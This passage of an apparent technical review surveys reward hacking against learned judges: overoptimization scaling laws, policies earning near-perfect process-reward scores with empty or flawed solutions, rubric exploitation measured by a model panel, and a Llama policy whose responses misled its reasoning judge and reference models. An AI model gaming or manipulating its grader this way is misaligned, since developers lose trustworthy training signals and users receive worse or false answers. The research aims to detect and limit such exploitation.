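| 45 | 50 | 50 | 97.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 91 | 99.6 |

At first the judge helps a lot by removing nearly all the ordinary wrong answers. Answers containing the phrase pass only slightly more often than correct ones (100% against 95%), so the phrase spreads slowly, but by round 90 it dominates and the policy is less accurate than it was at the start. The judge's score rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would think the run was still improving.

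If the phrase passed only 90% of the time, training would gradually replace it with correct answers. But this can't happen on problems the policy can't solve at all, because there are no correct rollouts to reinforce.

### Reward that rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern at OpenAI. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores and used the large model's score, which they called the gold score, only to check how well the policies were really doing.

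As a policy moved away from its starting point, the small judge's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gold score after reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the starting policy scores 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. At 2.7 times that distance, it is back to zero and all the improvement has gone.

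They also tested a simpler way of optimizing against a judge, which is to sample $n$ responses and keep the one the judge scores highest. With this method, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve to data already collected.

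Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A larger policy made little difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. A KL penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

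Random noise in the judge's scores would not normally produce the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers so long that the extra length makes them worse.

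They also considered a policy that actively manipulates its judge. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that their formula might not hold for models that could.

The formula has held up outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods such as DPO, which need no separate judge, and finds that it fits with half the error of a quadratic curve. But both papers use a model's judgments in place of human ones, so a fault shared by the judge and the model that checks it would not show up in either paper's curves.

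### Training on step scores alone

Mathematics questions with known answers avoid that problem because they can be checked exactly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME. The only reward in each run was a PRM's score. They tracked accuracy separately by comparing the final answers with the correct ones.

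The two process reward models measure different things, so the reward was computed differently for each. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success at each step, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first wrong step, so the reward was its lowest step score.

With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The abstract reports near-perfect rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which fits the Qwen run better than the Skywork run.

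The policy trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning, while the one trained with the Qwen PRM announced that it would solve the problem step by step and then stopped. That announcement contains no mistake, so the response's lowest step score was perfect. A judge that penalizes only errors does not penalize a response that attempts nothing, just as the binary factuality reward does not penalize "I don't know".

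Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. Solutions from the untrained policy averaged a score of 0.246, and those from the trained policy 0.641. After rewording, the trained policy's average fell to 0.472. The rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, and they attribute this share to style.

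The other 57% is hard to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component, but with accuracy near zero it can't reflect much improvement in the mathematics. It probably comes from features that survive rewording, such as the number of steps or the techniques a solution mentions. The 43% is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that rewording doesn't itself change the score. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, but that test used a larger Skywork PRM with 7 billion parameters. The split applies only to Skywork, since the Qwen run left no solutions to reword.

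That separate test would have been a poor guide to which PRM was safer to train on. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average and the larger Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. By this measure the Qwen PRM was much better at detecting errors, though it still missed many of the insertions. Yet it was the one that a policy exploited completely within 100 steps.

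The experiment is close to a worst case. A policy that solves about 3% of its problems produces very few correct rollouts to reward, and at that rate 77% of the rollouts that the judge in this section's opening example passed would be incorrect. No other reward constrained the policy, not even one for giving a final answer. Rahman and colleagues' policy became more accurate when trained on a PRM's verdicts alone, but it was stronger, had far more training problems and had to give exactly one final answer. The collapse therefore shows what can happen when nothing besides a PRM's score constrains the policy, but not that every policy trained on a PRM will collapse.

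### Measuring exploitation with a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, a judge marked each response against a rubric written for the question. In place of an exact checker, the researchers used a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which marked responses against the same rubrics but only for evaluation.

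In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

An increase in the judge's score mixes real improvement with credit the policy didn't deserve. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 questions and picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

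$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

The sums run over all criteria on all questions. $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. For example, if the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and all three panel members reject four of them while only two members reject another three, the rate is 40%, because a single vote in the response's favour makes $J$ 0.

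| Field | Judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. By the end, the panel unanimously found that the policy had failed to meet about two thirds of the criteria the weak judge newly credited it with meeting. With the strong judge, the judge's score and the panel's stayed close together.

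The increase is more informative than the starting level. Sampled responses vary, so some criteria gain credit between two checkpoints even if the policy has learned nothing, and a lenient judge will have credited many of these wrongly. Some of the initial 39% is therefore the judge's ordinary error rate. The increase of 26 points is harder to explain without exploitation. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also trained on medical questions with the weak judge, started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They wrote better answers by the panel's standard but exploited the judge's errors at about the same rate, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for larger policies.

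On HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Exploitation made most of the later training useless or slightly harmful in this case, but it was far less damaging than the collapse in the PRM experiment.

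### The errors behind the undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs and used language models to describe and sort them. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. For example, the judge might credit a response that recommends only an ECG when the criterion requires both an ECG and a blood test. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied, such as a warning to seek emergency care when the response merely called the symptoms serious. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic but too general, for example mentioning blood pressure medication when the criterion named a particular drug.

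The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The policies therefore seem to have led the judges to make more of the errors they were already making, as in the example with the stock phrase, rather than new kinds. However, a model sorted the errors into a fixed set of categories, so it could have put a new kind of error into an existing category.

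### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

The panel is expensive to run because three leading models have to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that needs no model other than the policy. Their self-internalization gap measures how differently the policy writes when it is given the rubric.

For each question $x$, they put the rubric $C$ into the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses. They then computed the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that the policy assigns to each response $o$ with and without the rubric:

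$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\,\big].$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote these responses with the rubric in its prompt. If the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap closes towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being given it, but it should not close if the policy learns to satisfy the judge in some other way.

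In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that improve over the same run will tend to correlate, so the timing is better evidence. With the weak judges, the gap narrowed until midway through training, then levelled off or widened. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training judge's score gave no reason to stop early.

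When the untrained model could read the rubric for each medical question, the panel gave its responses an average score of 0.75, far higher than any trained checkpoint reached without the rubric. This supports using such responses as a standard. It also means that the method depends on a model good enough to follow the rubric.

Stopping at the right moment made little difference in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint chosen by the training judge's score. The gap also can't reveal faults in the rubric itself, because it is measured against whatever the policy writes with the rubric.

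### Satisfying the rubric and getting worse

Those faults mattered even with the strong judge. When the three models on the panel used the rubric to compare medical answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78%.

They also rated the answers without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell in all four runs, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one.

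A possible reason is how the rubrics assign weight. About 90% of their weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depends on whether the claims are true or on leaving something out. The medical policy trained with the strong judge wrote answers 2.8 times as long as before, with more claims and more false claims. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every false claim it might make. Like the factuality rewards that led policies to pad their answers with safe claims, these rubrics gave the policy much to gain from adding material and little to lose if some of it was wrong.

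Part of the disagreement comes from the panel's instructions for the comparison without rubrics, which were to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with those instructions were bound to mark down a policy that had learned to write long lists. HealthBench mostly rewards the presence of content, and the same policy's score on it rose after training. The fall in factual correctness is more worrying than the fall in conciseness, since few users would want extra detail that is false, but both rest on the opinion of three models, and no human experts compared the answers.

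Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel and both training judges on about 3,200 rubric criteria in each field that human experts had already marked. These criteria came from other questions and from older models' answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the strong judge scored about 80 in both fields, no worse than the panel members. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Although the two judges differed by only four to six points on this fixed set of answers, the policy trained with the weak judge had an exploitation rate three or four times as high by the end of training. Each configuration was run only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

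### Similar judges, different policies

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found judges that were even closer on a fixed test but still trained very different policies. They had a reference model, gpt-oss-120b, score responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference on 738 test examples (100 is perfect agreement), and how the reference score changed for policies trained with that judge.

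| Judge | Agreement | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | Never gets high |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the reference model's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the reference model's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

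A developer who compared the judges only on agreement would choose the 14B judge with rubrics, but the policies trained with it turned out badly. The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet training with them gave opposite results. During policy training, the scores that each judge gave rose almost to the maximum.

For the judges that did not reason, the curves resemble those of Gao and colleagues from four years earlier. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Longer reasoning helped. An 8B judge that wrote about 40 tokens before its verdict was easier to exploit than one that wrote 200, and policies trained with either did worse on average than those trained with a judge that wrote almost 1,000.

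When Liu and colleagues read the responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had not done what users asked. The responses instead contained text that misled the reasoning judge about the task and about the quality of the response. All 100 or so responses they inspected followed this pattern. The reference score had kept rising because the text misled the reference model too.

The pattern also misled a model from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, this 8-billion-parameter policy won 89.6% of the creative writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% of the comparisons on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Policies based on two other models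 did worse on the benchmark, so the result may depend partly on the starting model.

Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative responses in early trials, so they had already included rules against them in the judges' instructions. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still accepted it.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the judges is that those trained to imitate the reference model's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses. A policy's score from the reference model falls when it exploits an error peculiar to its own judge, but rises when the reference model shares that error. On this reading, both groups of policies exploited their judges, but the reference model's scores revealed it in only one group. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that reasoning judges trained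 without the imitation stage behaved like judges that do not reason.

This weakens the evidence from any experiment that uses a model as the reference, including the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues. Three models from different companies are probably harder to mislead with the same kind of response than one model is, but one kind of response misled both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, even though they had different instructions and tasks. OpenAI made both, so they may have more in common than most pairs of judges. People discovered the problem by reading the outputs.

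Gao and colleagues had thought manipulation would require more powerful models. The 8B policy is larger than theirs but far from powerful by 2026 standards, and its training looks like trial and error. The reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as one would expect if the policy occasionally produced something that worked and training then amplified it.

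A more capable model might also learn what its grader rewards and deliberately aim for it. A change in behaviour alone can't establish this, because a model that adopts a coding style it believes its grader favours may simply have concluded that the user likes that style too. OpenAI researchers have therefore designed a test in which they train a model to believe that its grader has certain preferences, then put those preferences in conflict with the user's or the developer's. A model that follows the grader in such a conflict is seeking reward in a stronger sense than the mechanism in this section requires.

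### Exploitation in production training

The policies in these controlled experiments had 1 to 32 billion parameters, were mostly open models, and received far less training than commercial systems do. There are few published accounts of policies exploiting their judges in production, and those are less precise.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that comes close to a policy exploiting its judge. After the release of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other responses to the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

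The habit then spread to responses without the personality, although the reward did not apply to them. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread it, because the supervised training data included some of the model's own rollouts. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove the behavior it reinforced. GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it also had the habit.

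The case concerns style, and a stray mention of a goblin is easier to notice than a false claim that a judge has learned to accept. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a learned judge, so the case is better evidence for the general mechanism than for any conclusion about judges of truth or reasoning.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), Hu, Ward and colleagues note that developers have reported reward hacking in their recent leading models. They add that policies trained against language-model judges can learn to cheat in ways the judges miss. But the reward hacking that developers report includes cheating on tests that a program scores, and the paper's own experiments use small models. Only the developers of the largest models can measure how often learned judges of accuracy or reasoning mislead those models' training.

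## Which errors in a judge do damage

Judges that do almost equally well on a fixed test can train very different policies, so the number of errors a judge makes is a poor guide to the harm it will do. The kind of error may be a better guide. A judge can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). A judge that scores on a scale is optimistic if its scores average above the true quality and pessimistic if they average below it.

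A judge's errors can be random or systematic. Random errors occur at one fixed rate on correct responses and another on wrong responses, whatever the text contains. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the response, such as its format or a particular phrase, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid.

Because GRPO cancels uniform leniency, an optimistic judge does no harm as long as it ranks responses correctly. Selection error measures how often it fails to. It is the chance that, of two texts with different true quality, the judge prefers the worse one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 0 and a coin toss gives 0.5. If a judge only accepts or rejects, and its errors are random, its selection error on a pair of one correct and one wrong response is

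$$\frac{f_+ + f_-}{2},$$

where $f_+$ is the share of wrong responses it accepts and $f_-$ the share of correct responses it rejects. On such pairs, the judge in the earlier stock-phrase example had a selection error of only 0.075, yet training against it eventually made the policy worse. Selection error is an average over the texts a developer happens to test, and a rare phrase that always passes hardly changes it.

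### Seven degraded verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection error can predict the harm. It used access control as the task because a program can compute the true quality of a written explanation there. A gate is a list of rules that allows or blocks a request, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the destination, with only 124,416 combinations, so a program can try them all.

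The policy is given the gate, the request and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing them guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if no feature can be dropped. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excess length or for misstating the decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, so its precision was 3/8, its recall 1 and its reward 0.55.

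The researchers then damaged one part of this reward at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on each degraded version and used the exact reward only to measure the results. The policy's true quality was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| What the verifier does | Selection error | Average score minus true quality | Steps without a learning signal | True quality after training |
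|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome check: looks only for the right decision word | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: asks how far the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: ignores irrelevant features | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Noise: misreads each feature as cited or uncited 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
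| The same at 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same at 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories: confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated gate: lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model: lists the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

Training on the exact reward raised quality to an average of 0.871 on gates the policy had never seen. Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered quality to 0.667 in one run, while the verifier's score on the same explanations was 0.940. Citing more features can only make an explanation more sufficient, so the policy padded its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also got shorter, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

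The outcome check failed for a different reason. Nearly every rollout contained the right decision word, so in 137 of 150 steps all the scores in the group were equal and the policy learned nothing from those steps. The policy's quality was about the same at the end of training as at the start.

Random noise at 15% lowered quality about as much as the sufficiency verifier did. But a developer would have noticed the noise, because the noisy verifier's scores fell below the true quality, while the sufficiency verifier's scores were near perfect.

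### How well selection error predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the shortfall from the exact reward's average of 0.871. Every verifier with a selection error of 0.19 or more fell short by at least 0.15, while all those with 0.09 or less came within 0.07, which is also the gap between the two runs on the exact reward. No verifier had a selection error between 0.09 and 0.19, so the experiment does not show at what error the damage begins.

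They also fitted a formula,

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that gave any learning signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so they conclude that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reaches the policy. The explanation they offer is that an optimistic verifier pays for a bad habit the policy can acquire, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes signal.

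This asymmetry depends on $u$, which a developer can learn only from a short trial run. With selection error alone, the published values give slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. Much of the change comes from the outcome check, which hardly updated the policy, and without it the optimistic slope is about 1.0. The ratio of 2.3 therefore overstates the evidence that optimistic errors do more harm.

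The researchers also measured these selection errors after the first set of runs, so the formula was fitted to results they already had. They then repeated the experiment with different software, a second 4B-class model (Phi-3.5-mini) and various training settings. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policy padded its citations every time. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in numerical precision, number of trained weights and amount of training did not explain the gap. Starting from a better-trained version of Phi-3.5-mini raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, so a policy may need some competence before it can exploit this error.

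The padding also carried over to real access rules. On five public rule sets that it had not trained on, the policy from the sufficiency run cited nearly every relevant feature along with many irrelevant ones. The average score did not reveal this problem on these rule sets. The policy averaged 0.779, the highest of six models, although the differences were within the margin of error.

All of this comes from one narrow task and models of about 4 billion parameters, and several verifiers had only one run.

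### The language model that did no harm

The policy trained with the language model, Claude Haiku, ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward. Claude Haiku only listed the features that an explanation cited. A program then compared that list with the exact minimal reasons and computed the reward. This task was much easier than those of the learned judges that policies have often exploited, so the result does not contradict those cases.

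The exploited judges decided whether a step was valid or a response met a criterion, so a policy could earn credit with text that sounded right. In this setup, a plausible explanation that cited irrelevant features still lost points, because the program checked the cited features against the ones that mattered. The policy could earn undeserved credit only by making Haiku misread what the explanation mentioned.

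The run was also short, at 150 steps. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained against a reasoning judge needed at least 700 steps before its manipulative responses increased sharply. The direction of Haiku's errors also depended on the text. Its scores were slightly too low on the test texts, but on the policy's own explanations at the start of training they averaged 0.884, when the true quality was 0.731. An audit can therefore find that a judge's scores are too low even though they will be too high on the text it scores in training.

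### How much random noise training tolerates

Papers that add errors to an exact checker disagree about how much they matter. The most optimistic answer comes from theory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors through Youden's index,

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong responses to $J$ times what it would be without errors. If $J$ is positive, the theory predicts slower learning with the same final result. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. A judge with random errors has a selection error of 0.5 when $J = 0$.

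Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested tolerance to noise by training Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. With no noise, its average validation score was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 point of that when they corrupted up to 20% of the results, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The margins are wide, with the 95% interval at 20% running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

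The effect of noise in the test results depends heavily on how it is added. If all the test results for a group of rollouts are reversed together with probability $p$, every advantage in the group reverses too, so the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times its normal value, or 60% of it at $p = 0.2$. The update still points the right way on average as long as $p$ is below one half. Reversing the results for single rollouts instead changed the order within a group, and 10% noise of this kind lowered the best score by 3.6 points. Reversing single test results lowered it by 4.6 points. Most of these comparisons had only one or two runs.

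The researchers also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, and note that this does not model persistent blind spots. When they used real judges to predict the test results, the judge's quality mattered more. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's reward rose.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier claims of robustness rested on random noise, while real checkers usually repeat the same mistakes. It also found that the supposedly wrong labels in one influential experiment included correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the noisy-data paper found that replacing correct reference answers with a model's wrong answers lowered accuracy by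 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Even random noise can do more harm than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH problems with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30%. Of the 46 studies they found that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the field may be overestimating how much noise other models tolerate.

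The damage also depends on the training algorithm. An early version of the access-control experiment had no limit on the size of each update and used a higher learning rate and smaller groups. In that version, the run with 15% noise collapsed to a quality of 0.083. The 15% is the chance of misreading each of ten features, so the verifier misreads at least one feature in 80% of rollouts. This collapse therefore doesn't contradict the small losses that Plesner and colleagues measured at the same nominal rate.

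### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on the same task. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker to which they added one kind of error at a time. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of sums correctly. The table shows the percentages after training.

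| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
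| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic rejection did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid it. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. If the checker rejects every answer to some type of question, the policy can't avoid the error and learns nothing about that type.

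Systematic acceptance did far more damage, and the amount depended on what the policies wrote along with the trigger. The policies trained on "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working. Once every rollout contained it, learning stopped because all the scores were equal. With "python", the policies wrote code they could not run and invented its output, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

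Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that an exact checker would give to responses containing the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's responses and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. When it was rewarded, the policy's score levelled off at 0.68. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it led the policy to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and the final score was 0.02. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The phrase disappeared during training, and the policy's score reached 0.89.

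Both quantities can be measured before training, so the harm is partly predictable if the developer knows the trigger. The checker's error rate doesn't predict the harm. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer causes fewer initial errors than accepting them on both sides, but it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. The harm also depends on the policy. The same faulty checker didn't harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because that model never wrote "python" during training.

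These errors were artificial, and real systematic errors may or may not do damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which the judge accepted generic openings to an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs came to consist of one such opening. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the standard tests for a set of programming problems, where some tests accept wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other tests unchanged, and the policy did not exploit them more over 800 steps.

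The access-control experiment has a related weakness. The researchers measured selection errors on six kinds of test text, including an explanation padded with every feature. Because they had thought to include that kind, the audit detected the flaw that the policy later exploited. The checker that accepts "python" would have a selection error of 0 on any set of test texts without that word.

### False positives against false negatives

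Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and randomly reversed the rewards of individual rollouts. They did one run for each combination of settings.

The paper's published formulas don't support its conclusion well. For the larger model, the fitted formula predicts that final accuracy would rise by 8.5 points with a 30% rate of false positives alone and by 7.8 points with the same rate of false negatives alone. These gains are almost equal, and it is doubtful that either error really helps. For the smaller model, the formula predicts a loss of 6.1 points from false positives and 2.1 from false negatives, so false positives do more harm, which is the reverse of the paper's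 claim.

Other experiments with random errors more often find that false positives do more damage than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times in each setting. Under GRPO, average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.8% with 10% false positives and to 47.8% with 10% false negatives. Gupta and Joshi also found false positives more harmful in the code experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, where the policy scored 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, at the same value of $J$. Egashira and colleagues found the same for Qwen but the opposite for OLMo. The experiments by Plesner and colleagues can't settle the question, because with their whole-group errors, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

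How often the policy succeeds could explain much of the disagreement. In a large group, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong rollout is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where $q$ is the share of all rollouts that the judge accepts. If a policy solves 10% of problems, this difference is 3.33 with a perfect judge, 3.14 with 10% false negatives and 2.29 with 10% false positives. If it solves 90%, the last two figures swap places. False positives should therefore do more harm on hard problems, where most rollouts are wrong, and false negatives on easy ones.

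Most of the results fit this calculation. The code policy in *Rate or Fate?* scored only 20.8 even without noise, and it lost more from false positives than from false negatives. OLMo reached 93.5% and lost more from false negatives. In the experiments of Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the weaker model lost more from false positives, and the stronger one showed hardly any difference between the two. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception because it reached 85.6% but still lost slightly more from false positives. The calculation applies only to random errors. A policy that learns to trigger false positives makes them more frequent as it trains, so the rate measured at the start no longer describes the judge.

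## Designs that limit exploitation

A developer rarely knows in advance which phrase or format a judge will overrate, so a remedy has to limit how much a policy can gain from undiscovered errors. Besides using a stronger judge or adding a meta-verifier, the developer can give priority to an exact checker, combine several judges, retrain the judge as the policy changes, restrict how far the policy moves, or change what the judge reads.

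### Giving an exact checker priority

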